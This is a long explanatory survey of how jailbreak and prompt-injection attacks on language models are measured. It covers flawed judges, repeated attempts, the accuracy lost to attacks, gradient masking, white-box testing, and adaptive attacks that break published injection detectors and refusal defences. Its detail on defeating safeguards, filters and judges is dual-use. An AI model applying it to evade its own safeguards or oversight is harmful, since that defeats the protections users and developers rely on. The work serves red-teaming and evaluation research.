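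Judges can differ widely on whether an attack succeeded, as in this invented example. Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for bread recipes, and an attack gets this reply: "I'm sorry your last loaf failed. Mix 500 g of flour, 350 g of water, 10 g of salt and 7 g of yeast, knead, leave to rise for an hour, then bake for 35 minutes at 100°C." The recipe is sound except for the oven temperature, which should be about 220°C.

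| Judge | Basis for the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | The reply contains "I'm sorry" | Refusal |
| Yes-or-no classifier | The reply gives a recipe | Success |
| Language model with a scoring rubric | The recipe is specific and fairly convincing | 0.875 out of 1 |
| Expert reader | One step is wrong, but a cook would correct it | Partial success |
| Capability test | Somebody follows the recipe exactly | Failure, because the loaf is undercooked |

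### Refusal phrases

Phrase matching takes little compute and always gives the same result for the same reply, but it misses some successful attacks and counts some failed ones as successes. When Agnihotri and colleagues compared judges, it overestimated refusals because it flagged stock disclaimers in otherwise harmless answers. In tests of attacks, the larger problem is usually that it counts unhelpful replies as successes because they contain no refusal phrase.

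Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests each, or 150 cases per attack. The translation attack ranked first by phrase matching, with 144 successes (96.0%). It had only four successes (2.7%) and ranked last when a language model judged the results using the StrongREJECT rubric, described below. GCG's average success rate was 66% by phrase matching, 27% by the rubric and 21% by a trained classifier.

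### Classifiers and language-model judges

A trained classifier learns from examples to label a reply as harmful or harmless. The HarmBench benchmark supplies one, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights that gives a yes-or-no verdict. StrongREJECT instead gives a language model a written rubric with three questions. The model decides whether the reply refuses (r = 1 if it does, otherwise 0), then rates how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (c), each from 1 to 5. The score is:

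score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

The bread reply might get r = 0, s = 5 and c = 4, for a score of 7/8 = 0.875. A refusal scores 0, as does a reply that is neither specific nor convincing. Souly and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate the rubric judge, so that researchers can run a judge on their own computers.

As a check on the judges, five paid raters scored each of 1,361 replies from four models, covering 17 jailbreaks. The table compares four judges with the median human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bias is the judge's average score minus the human average. Ranking agreement measures how closely the judge's ordering of the jailbreaks matches people's, from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order).

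| Judge | Bias | Average error | Ranking agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

Phrase matching overstated attack success by almost half the scale, while the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges gave scores close to the human ratings. But these tests didn't measure how the judges would perform on attacks and models that the judges' developers had not tried.

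*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automated judges on replies from five attacks on four open models. People labeled 6,642 replies that the small StrongREJECT model had scored as harmful, and rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, apparently having swapped two percentages.) On a balanced subset of 2,746 replies, four other judges, including HarmBench's, did only slightly better than chance on average. This test was hard because it left out easy refusals and included only harmless replies that StrongREJECT had already misjudged. But attack papers also draw their reported successes from replies that a judge has marked as harmful.

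A judge whose error rates differ between attacks can also reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues give the general formula, in which the reported success rate is the true success rate times the share of successes the judge recognises, plus the true failure rate times the share of failures it wrongly flags. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful replies, 5% of harmless fluent replies and 40% of harmless garbled replies. An attack that produces fluent text and truly succeeds on 30% of requests gets a reported rate of 0.9 × 30% + 0.05 × 70% = 30.5%. An attack that produces garbled text and truly succeeds on 10% gets 0.9 × 10% + 0.4 × 90% = 45%.

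Judges also miss harmful replies. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the replies increased the share of harmful replies that a judge labelled safe by up to 24 percentage points. Changes designed to fool the judges made some of them label every harmful reply safe. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect a weak judge rather than a strong safeguard.

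Judges' accuracy also depends on the subject matter. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges were better at spotting explicit violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that judges react to superficial features of a reply and can change their verdict when they score the same reply again. Judges that agree more with people were not necessarily harder to mislead with such features. A carefully chosen panel of judges reduced the problem but did not remove it.

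### Human readers and capability tests

Researchers usually check automatic judges against human judgments, and people can be consistent on simple questions. Agnihotri and colleagues had two people decide whether each of 200 replies was a refusal, and the two agreed on 195. ChatGPT-5's verdicts correlated with the human verdicts at 0.98, compared with 0.79 for the open model GLM-4 and 0.75 for phrase matching. The replies came from only ten prompts, and the correlations compare totals for each model, so errors on individual replies could cancel out.

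It is harder to decide whether an answer would help someone do harm than whether the model complied. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated willingness to comply and ignored technical accuracy, so instructions that would fail could still count as harmful. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that judging such instructions takes expertise that even human readers often lack. An expert also can't tell from reading an answer whether the model would have given a better one without its safeguards.

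A capability test avoids some of these problems by using tasks with checkable results, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that must pass automatic tests. It can't cover every kind of harm, because some harmful outputs, such as a threatening letter, have no correct answer to check.

### Separating the outcomes

Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, kept these questions apart when they removed refusal directions from small open models. They measured refusals, attempts, correct work on defensive security tasks, general ability, and compliance with harmful requests outside those tasks. Their analysis separates several outcomes that a single success rate would combine:

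- Useful recovery: the model refuses less and does the task better, with its general ability intact.
- Useless non-refusal: the model attempts the task but does no better.
- Degradation: the intervention damages the model's ability.
- Spillover: the model also starts to comply with harmful requests outside the authorised tasks.
- Instability: the model produces broken output.
- Scorer disagreement: different ways of scoring give different verdicts on the same reply.

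They also removed a random direction of the same kind as a control. Any change to a model's activations can alter its behaviour, so a result that a random direction reproduces is not evidence that the chosen direction matters. On three Qwen models, removing either the refusal direction or a random direction lowered refusals of security tasks from 17% to 11%. Removing the refusal direction raised the task score slightly, to 0.50, and spillover sharply, to 47%. With the random direction, the score was 0.47 and spillover stayed at 10%.

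The refusal direction therefore controlled refusals of harmful requests, but the small gain in skill could be noise. In a separate test on one model, removing a random direction at different layers gave task scores from 0.43 to 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the unmodified model. The scoring was also crude because it checked answers for required concepts. The spillover rates came from only ten prompts per model. When Isaac and Gervais ran automatic tests on four code repairs, the unmodified and ablated models each passed one.

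### Ability lost through the attack

The loss of ability can come from the attack itself. Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the jailbreak tax and measure it on harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions about mathematics or biology, then attacked those refusals. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

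tax = (accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the jailbroken model) / accuracy of the original model

The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answers after the attack. If the original model gets 90% right and the jailbroken model gets 60% of its answers right, the tax is (90 − 60)/90 = 33%. The formula does not depend on how often the attack gets an answer, so a report should also give the success rate. If the attack gets answers to only half the questions, the tester gets correct answers to only 30% of all the questions.

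The tax varied widely among eight attacks. PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request, had a tax of 91%, reducing accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from the original Llama 3.1 70B's 93.9% to about 8%. Fine-tuning and many-shot prompting, which fills the prompt with examples, preserved most of the accuracy. Attacks with similar success rates, such as GCG and another rewriting method on the same problems, had very different taxes. The tax was no smaller for larger models and did not clearly rise with problem difficulty.

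Nikolić and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safeguards by rewording math problems to mention bombs or drugs. To check that rewording alone didn't lower accuracy, they made another version about unicorns and potions and kept only the questions the model answered correctly in that form. The PAIR jailbreak got answers to more than 99% of the bomb and drug problems, but jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 26%.

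Souly and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested 37 jailbreaks where there was no refusal to overcome. They applied the jailbreaks to requests sent to a model trained to comply with everything, and to exam questions sent to GPT-4o. In both cases, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals elsewhere tended to reduce answer quality more.

A tester who uses a high-tax attack to check whether a model has dangerous knowledge may therefore get poor answers and underestimate what the model knows. Fine-tuning is a better test of what someone with the weights could obtain. None of the eight attacks used embeddings or refusal-direction ablation, so testers would need to measure the tax of those methods separately.

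### How the count changes the result

A request usually counts as broken if any attempt on it succeeds, so more attempts raise the rate even if the attack gets no better, as with Rajput and Subramanyam's sampled suffixes. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100 = 63.4%. After 400 attempts it is 98%. For any p above zero, the chance approaches 100% as attempts increase, so a success rate means little without the number of attempts.

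Averages over requests can also hide differences between models. Suppose each of 100 requests has a 1% chance of success per attempt on model A, while on model B one request always works and the other 99 never do. Both models have an average success rate of 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts per request, the expected share of requests that have succeeded at least once is 63% on model A and still 1% on model B. But if the one request that always works on model B is the dangerous one, the average hides the most important failure.

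Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of repeating harmful requests without any attack. When they asked each of 50 requests once, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no successful replies. They then asked each unchanged request 100 times at an ordinary randomness setting. At least one reply counted as a success for 100% of requests by phrase matching, 80% by a classifier and 50% by the rubric judge. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%. A fair baseline for an attack that gets 100 attempts is therefore the plain request asked 100 times.

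The number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. On Vicuna, an attack that sets requests in a fictional story succeeded on 32% of them, and one that rewords requests succeeded on 64%. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack at most five replies per request, the story attack's rate rose to 66% and the rewording attack's fell to 16%. The limit also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not fully explain the reversal.

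*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting attacks that test a single final prompt separately from attacks that try many, since not every attacker can keep trying.

### Attacks that exploit the judge

Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will report a 63% success rate after 100 attempts per request against a model that never complies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that judge errors produced much of the reported success of Best-of-N, an attack that makes random changes to a request, samples up to 10,000 replies and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful.

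An optimiser can exploit a judge more directly if the judge's score is part of its objective, as in Geisler and colleagues' version of GCG. If the judge gives high scores to a certain style of harmless text, the search can end up producing that style. AI agents that run attacks can also game their evaluation (see the section on skill and computing power).

Testing on held-out requests is only a partial remedy, because a style that fools the judge may fool it on new requests too. The final score should therefore also come from a second judge that was not used in the search. Two judges trained on similar data may still make the same mistakes, so manual checks are also necessary. Beyer and colleagues suggest reading about 100 outputs for each new attack or defence.

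If 60 of 100 randomly chosen apparent successes are real, the judge's precision is about 60%, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points. Multiplying a reported success rate of 50% by this precision gives a corrected rate of 30%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses this correction and recommends collecting several apparent successes per request. The correction does not account for harmful replies that the judge missed, and it requires a separate precision estimate for each attack and model.

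### Noise between evaluations

Even with a perfect judge, estimates of an attack's success rate would be considerably uncertain, because most test sets are small. Beyer and colleagues note that common sets have 100 to 500 requests and that some papers use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

Small software choices also affect the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable settings for the chat format, the numerical precision and the filter that excludes tokens a user could not type. Success rates ranged from 71% to 85%. On Llama 2 7B, accounting for an invisible space at the start of each reply raised the rate from 63% to 91%. These rates are higher than the 32% to 56% in the GCG papers compared earlier, partly because Beyer and colleagues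 judged the replies at every step of the search rather than only at the end.

They also compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on 5.27 million replies from ten attacks on 25 models. StrongREJECT gave consistently lower success rates. The gap reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, so the choice of judge can favour one model over another.

Errors by an automatic judge can change the conclusion of a comparison between models. OpenAI published results for its o1 model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. Beyer and colleagues read the approximate rates from a chart, which showed that the automatic judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses and 78.9% of Claude's as safe. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The judge had made more mistakes on Claude's responses than on o1's, and after human checks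 the rates were 92% and 90%, a gap that would arise by chance about 38% of the time. Beyer and colleagues do not dispute OpenAI's overall findings, which also rest on larger internal tests.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small studies can still establish large effects. With 50 requests per attack and success rates near 50%, two attacks must differ by about 20 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A rise from 5% to 95% easily exceeds that threshold, but many of the improvements reported in attack papers do not.

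## Whether attacks that use the weights find more than prompting does

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should have white-box access even to a system that the public will only use through an interface, because tests that use the weights find problems that prompting misses. Some of their four premises follow largely from definitions, but the others depend on experiments, which have given more mixed results on language models than they did earlier on image classifiers.

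### The argument, premise by premise

The argument rests on the premise that a white-box tester can do everything a black-box tester can. Casper and colleagues sort testing techniques by the access they need. Standard test sets, handwritten attacks, strings copied from an attack on another model, and searches without gradients need only the ability to send queries, so a tester with the weights can use all of them. A tester who can only send queries can't compute gradients or change activations. The premise follows from the definitions of access, so no experiment can refute it, but it assumes that the tester has the whole system. Someone who receives the main model's weights but not the filters around it can't test messages on the finished product, which any customer can do.

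Another premise is that gradients make the search for failures efficient. Random testing rarely finds rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. To direct the search, a tester needs to know which changes to the input bring a failure closer. Without gradients, the tester can nudge each input number up and down and compare the two losses. For a prompt of 20 tokens with 1,000 numbers in each embedding, that takes 2 × 20,000 = 40,000 runs of the model. One backward pass gives all 20,000 slopes using only as much computation as a few runs.

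That saving is a mathematical fact, but only experiments can show whether it produces better attacks. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are harder to use on text than on images. They also point out that many black-box attacks are indirect versions of white-box ones. Some estimate gradients from many queries, and others reuse strings optimised on an open model.

Casper and colleagues also claim that gradient search finds failures people would not think of. Black-box methods mostly produce natural language, while gradient search produces strings that look like noise and that a person is very unlikely to guess. GCG's results support this claim. But a method that finds unusual failures doesn't necessarily find more failures or worse ones. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods are competitive against language models, and that some of the most effective attacks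 involve people.

The last premise is that attacks on hidden activations support stronger assurances. In principle, if the perturbations a tester allows at some layer include every change that any text could cause there, a model that behaves well under all of them must also behave well on all text. In practice, a tester can't easily show that the allowed range is wide enough, and a search that finds no harmful perturbation doesn't prove that none exists. Casper and colleagues cite studies of image models as evidence that resistance to latent attacks carries over to ordinary inputs. The next section considers how well tampering attacks predict text attacks on language models.

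### The precedent from image classifiers

Much of the confidence in gradient attacks comes from their success against image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that simple algorithms that need little compute, such as projected gradient descent, broke defences against these attacks far more effectively than any human could.

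These attacks did not always work at first. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which their developers claimed would hold against attackers with full access. Seven relied on gradient masking. The paper's new attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partially, while keeping changes to the input within the size limits that each defence's developers had chosen.

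A one-pixel image can show how masking works and how an attacker gets around it. The pixel has a brightness of 0.52. The defence rounds brightness to the nearest tenth before the classifier uses it, and the classifier's loss on the correct label is twice the rounded brightness. The loss is now 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, and the attacker wants to raise it. A brightness of 0.53 still rounds to 0.5, so the gradient is zero and an ordinary gradient attack stops. But the classifier is still vulnerable, because a brightness of 0.56 rounds to 0.6 and raises the loss to 1.2.

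Athalye and colleagues kept the rounding when running the model but computed the gradient as if rounding left the value unchanged. The gradient becomes 2, and the attacker raises the brightness until it crosses 0.55. Some other defences changed the picture at random before classifying it, which makes a single gradient unreliable, so Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. Others passed the picture through so many repeated computations that the gradient became too small or too large to use. For these, they rewrote the problem in terms of different variables so that the attack no longer had to compute gradients through the repeated steps.

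Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, broke some of the same defences without using gradients. Their method changes all the pixels at once in a random pattern, applies the opposite change to the original image, and compares the two losses. Averaging many comparisons gives an estimated slope. With a step of 0.1 in the toy example, the two brightnesses are 0.62 and 0.42, which round to 0.6 and 0.4 and give losses of 1.2 and 0.8. The estimated slope is (1.2 − 0.8) / 0.2 = 2, the same value as before. The method works because its steps are large enough to cross the flat stretch, whereas a true gradient describes only the slope right around the current point.

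The table shows the share of pictures the classifiers still labelled correctly under attack, for three defences that both groups tested. The first column of results comes from Uesato and colleagues' re-run of the original kind of test.

| Defence | Original kind of test | Gradient-free attack (Uesato and colleagues) | Adapted gradient attack (Athalye and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 75% | under 10% | 9% |
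| Image processing that has no usable gradient | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Random changes to the picture | 36% | under 1% | 0% |

The two groups used different limits on the size of the change for the last two defences, so those results match only roughly. Neither group broke every defence, so the attacks could be used to tell a real defence from an apparent one. One classifier, which its developers had trained against strong gradient attacks, kept about 47% accuracy in both studies.

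The image results support the case for white-box testing, but they don't show that gradients alone are enough. The seven defences had looked strong against standard gradient attacks. To break them, researchers had to study how each defence worked and then repair the gradient or do without it.

### When a black-box attack does better

Carlini and colleagues argue that gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse than gradient attacks, because gradient attacks have more information. If a gradient-free attack does better, the gradients were probably misleading, and the tester has strong evidence of gradient masking. They advise checking this for each input as well as on average, because there should be very few inputs on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

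Athalye and colleagues list other signs of masking:

- One large step along the gradient works better than many small ones.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some inputs.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.
- Random changes find failures that the gradient attack missed.

The remedy is an adaptive attack, one designed or tuned against the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues think tests without adaptive attacks have very limited value. Researchers chose the default settings of existing attacks by trying them on existing defences, so those settings may work badly on a new one. The tester should ask what attack could defeat the new defence, and then try it. Carlini and colleagues also apply a principle from cryptography, that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows exactly how it works.

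Uesato and colleagues give the problem a formula. A model's obscurity to an attack is the gap between its true worst-case risk and the risk that the attack measures:

obscurity = true risk − measured risk

Researchers usually can't compute a model's true risk, but a stronger attack shows the minimum amount by which a weaker one underestimates it. For example, GCG succeeded on 2% of requests to a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, and Geisler and colleagues reached 23% by changing the attack's objective. Ordinary GCG therefore underestimated the highest achievable success rate on that model by at least 21 percentage points.

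Carlini and colleagues' rule is harder to apply to language models, because GCG is often weak even against models without a special defence. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares attacks on six ordinary chat models. It groups GCG with white-box attacks whose strings can be reused on closed models. The Code and Flip attacks put the request into a fixed template and need no access to the weights. GPTFuzzer uses another language model to write its prompts.

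| Attack | Queries allowed per request | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average over six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | not comparable | 7% | 22% | 7% | 5% | 30.0% |
| GCG | 15 | 42% | 40% | 15% | 2% | 49.7% |
| Code | 36 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 24% | 86.7% |
| Flip | 36 | 58% | 81% | 80% | 0% | 69.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | 80 | 39% | 79% | 34% | 1% | 49.2% |

The templates beat GCG on both Llama 2 and Llama 3. This is more likely because token swaps are a poor way to use a gradient than because of gradient masking, which the rule would imply if taken literally. The budgets also differ. GCG matched GPTFuzzer's average with fewer than a fifth as many queries, but that count excludes the long search for each suffix.

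Testers can still use the rule if they run the same attacks on the model without the defence. If GCG succeeds 40% of the time and a template 100% before the developer adds a defence, a similar gap afterwards is no sign of masking. If GCG falls to 2% while the template stays at 100%, masking is a serious possibility, but the defence might instead be blocking strings that look like noise. An embedding attack with no limit on perturbation size can help testers tell which, because it doesn't depend on token swaps. If it also fails, they should suspect the gradient or the attack's settings.

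### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences for language models with attacks adapted to each one. They used gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human attackers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

All four kinds of attacker repeatedly propose candidates, score them, and use the best ones to improve the next attempt. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training proposes a text, receives the target's reply and a score, and tries again, for five rounds. It has 32 of these sessions for each target, and training then makes its more successful proposals more likely. In the evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier candidates, and another model rates the results from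 1 to 10. For the human attacks, the researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

"The Attacker Moves Second" reports a gradient attack on only one of its twelve defences, RPO, which uses gradients to find a protective text and adds it to the prompt. On HarmBench requests, the gradient attack GCG succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The paper generally recommends methods that work directly on text, because wording has large and unpredictable effects on a model and current gradient attacks are "still unreliable".

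Most of the twelve defences target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI assistant reads for a user, such as an email. The table gives attack success rates against seven of these defences on assistants built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template that doesn't adapt to the defence.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Evolutionary search |
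|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special delimiters | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Repeats the run with a harmless request and looks for the same actions | 0% | 89% |

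The other four defences also failed. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against circuit breakers and against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions. The evolutionary search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, another trained defence, compared with 5% for the fixed attack. Against Data Sentinel, which checks whether an input distracts a model from a secret task, reinforcement learning made the target do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would.

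Success rates depended on the underlying model as well as the defence. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, and the search succeeded 75% of the time without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search to raise these figures, but did not run one.

They also compared people with the evolutionary search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search, with up to 800 queries per combination, succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours people because it sets the combined results of everyone who tried against one run of the search. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

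### What these results mean for white-box testing

Nasr and colleagues' results are consistent with the superset premise, which concerns the best possible tester. A tester with the weights could also run reinforcement learning, hold a competition, or hire a past winner. But the results show that a tester who uses the weights only for GCG may find less than a tester without them who puts more effort into prompting. Actual testers have limited time, and tuning a gradient attack leaves less of it for writing prompts.

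The successful attackers were also better informed than ordinary black-box testers. On RPO and circuit breakers, the reinforcement-learning score included the probability that the target model gave to a chosen harmful text. An ordinary chat window doesn't show such probabilities, and Casper and colleagues would class access to them as grey-box. The attacker model also received the methods section of each defence's paper. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search had a 76% success rate without information about how the defence worked and 95% with it. The human participants had much less help. They could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions, but the organisers did not tell them that a defence might be in place.

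The low opinion of gradient attacks may also partly reflect default settings. Nasr and colleagues used GCG as Zou and colleagues published it in 2023. Later objectives roughly doubled its success rate on Llama 3 8B, and an embedding attack that had looked weak against circuit breakers broke them completely after a few simple changes. A weak result from an untuned gradient attack is therefore poor evidence about gradient attacks in general. The same caution applies to results from the other methods, since Nasr and colleagues wrote a separate scoring function for each defence they attacked with reinforcement learning. They didn't compare the methods with equal tuning, so it's unclear which would do better. AI agents can now do some of this tuning, as a later section explains.

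Comparisons between whole families of attack are even less reliable. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 272 studies in *SoK* and ran 20 attacks on 11 models. They found that leaving out a single method can reverse one family's advantage over another. For example, if two white-box attacks succeeded on 40% and 50% of requests and two black-box attacks on 30% and 90%, the black-box family would have the higher average, 60% to 45%. Without its best attack, its average would fall to 30%, below the white-box family's 45%.

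Readable and unreadable attacks can also expose different faults. The perplexity filter that stopped most GCG suffixes did nothing against AutoDAN's readable prompts. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as broken if any attack breaks it, instead of averaging each attack separately and reporting the best. Suppose a gradient attack and a prompting attack each break 40 of 100 requests. The combined rate is 40% if they break the same 40, but 70% if they share only 10. Reporting the better attack gives 40% in both cases. Few attack papers publish this overlap, though it is the most direct measure of what access to the weights adds. Casper and colleagues also suggest hybrid attacks, in which one method's result is the starting point for another. A tester could begin a gradient search from a prompt that a person wrote.

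### Why the main model's weights say little about a filter

A filter is usually a separate model with weights of its own. To get a harmful reply through both, an attacker has to lower two losses at once:

total loss = loss on the main model + w × loss on the filter

The filter's loss is low when the filter scores the text as harmless, and w sets how much that loss counts. A tester with only the main model's weights can compute the gradient of the main model's loss but not of the filter's, so the search moves towards text that overcomes refusal training, whether or not the filter would block it. If 40 of 100 suffixes work on the main model, and the filter independently misses 5% of harmful replies, only about two get through. The whole system could then look safe, even though a search that took account of the filter might find many more suffixes that work.

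An embedding attack is even less informative about an input filter, since it produces no text for the filter to check. An output filter could still check the reply. Black-box access doesn't let a tester study the filter separately either, so a complete test needs the filter's weights, or at least its scores, as well as the main model's weights.

Nasr and colleagues' search needed only each detector's confidence score and verdict to reach an attack success rate of 90% or more on Gemini 2.5 Pro against three of the four detectors. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office instructions, which a detector can't block without also blocking a lot of legitimate text. These rates may not apply to filters that look for dangerous content, because weapon instructions have to appear in the reply in some form, whereas an injected instruction can pass as an ordinary request. Nasr and colleagues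 still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

### Where the weights help most and least

Access to the weights is most useful for tests that have no equivalent in prompting, such as ablating a refusal direction, perturbing a hidden layer or fine-tuning freely. These tests show what somebody could do with a published or stolen model. They also help a tester find out whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or merely refuses to share it.

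Access to the weights also helps a great deal in checking a claimed defence. A tester can try GCG, an embedding attack and a gradient-free attack on the same model, with and without the defence, and look for signs of gradient masking. The MELON result suggests that a written description of the defence can be just as valuable, and developers give up much less by sharing it.

Access to the weights helps less when the aim is to find text that gets past an ordinary model's refusals. Good templates, automated searches and skilled people often do at least as well as GCG at this, so gradient search is mainly useful for finding failures that those methods miss. The weights help least in testing a finished product that has filters, long conversations and surrounding software, because most of its weak points lie outside the main model. A tester with limited time would do better to start with people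 and text-based searches against the whole system.

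## What the results show about worst-case behaviour

An attack success rate measures how a safeguard performs on the inputs testers tried. The safeguard's worst-case behaviour also depends on the far more numerous inputs they didn't try. A successful attack therefore shows that the safeguard can fail, but a failed attack doesn't rule out failure on an untested input.

### Why every attack result is a lower bound

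Take a single request. Let H(x) be the harmfulness of the model's reply to input x, from 0 to 1, and let X be the set of inputs that the limits of the test allow. The worst case is:

W = max over x in X of H(x)

A tester can try only some of these inputs. If T is the set of inputs the tester tried, the most harmful reply found is:

M = max over x in T of H(x) ≤ W

The inequality holds because every input in T is also in X, and adding inputs to a set can't lower its maximum. If the judge is right and one reply scores 0.9, W is at least 0.9. But if the highest score in a thousand attempts is 0.1, W could still be anything from 0.1 to 1. Likewise, if text attacks break 40 out of 100 requests, the true share of requests that some allowed text can break is at least 40%.

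If 300 messages drawn at random from ordinary traffic produce no harmful reply, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such messages would produce one, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. This limits the average rate over ordinary traffic but not the worst case, because attackers don't choose their messages at random.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows one way to account for failed attacks. It studies Best-of-N, an attack that samples many randomly altered versions of a request, and models each request as having a barrier that measures how hard it is to break. Some requests remained unbroken after around 10,000 attempts. The study treats these as censored observations, meaning their barriers are known only to exceed some value. Leaving them out lowered the average barrier for a Llama model from 2.75 to 2.05, which made the model look easier to break than it was. Counting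 them as permanently safe would make it look harder to break than it was.

### How a latent attack could limit the textual worst case

A tester who wants an upper bound can replace the set of text inputs with a larger set that is easier to search. Mathematicians call this a relaxation. Each text puts the model's embeddings or activations at particular values, while a latent attack allows every value within some range. If that range includes every value that text can cause, the latent worst case must be at least as bad as the textual one:

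W_text ≤ W_latent

If a reply that opens with "blue" stands in for harm, the toy model from the earlier sections shows what can go wrong. The worst text input is the token "please", which gives "blue" a probability of 55%. A tester with access to the embeddings starts from "now", at (0, 0), and may shift that embedding by up to a fixed distance.

| Size limit | Tokens the range includes | Highest probability of "blue" within the range |
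|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | now | 44% |
| 1 | now, please | 69% |
| 2.2 | now, please, blue | 93% |

With a limit of 0.3, the range leaves out "please", and even a perfect search finds only 44%, less than the 55% that a typed word achieves. A limit of 1 gives a figure above 55%, but only because the token it leaves out is a poor attack. Of the three limits, only 2.2 guarantees a figure at least as high as the worst case for typed text.

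The search can also underestimate the worst case. If the tester sets the limit at 2.2 but takes a single step of half the gradient, the embedding moves to (0.5, 0) and the probability reaches 51%. The true maximum within the limit is 93%, and the recorded 51% is lower than the probability that text inputs can reach.

A text attack on a real model can also lengthen the prompt, while many latent attacks only change the tokens already there. A tester could allow very large perturbations to be safe, but nearly every model would then fail completely, giving an upper bound of 100% that is correct but uninformative. This happened with embedding attacks that had no size limit.

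Suppose a text attack succeeds on 40% of requests and a latent attack on 70%. From these two figures alone, the worst-case success rate for text attacks could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. It could be below 70% because some of the latent successes may depend on activations that no text produces. But the optimiser may also have missed some latent attacks that work, so the true worst case could be, for example, 95% for latent attacks and 85% for text attacks.

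Fine-tuning doesn't fit this scheme. A fine-tuning test changes the weights and then sends plain requests, so text attacks on the original model are not special cases of it. Only experiments can show whether fine-tuning results are linked to the results of text attacks.

### Whether tampering attacks predict text attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment, reported in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They borrowed the safety engineering principle that a structure should withstand loads well above those it will meet in use. They tested whether attacks on a model's activations and weights could serve as the extra load, including for models that the public can only prompt.

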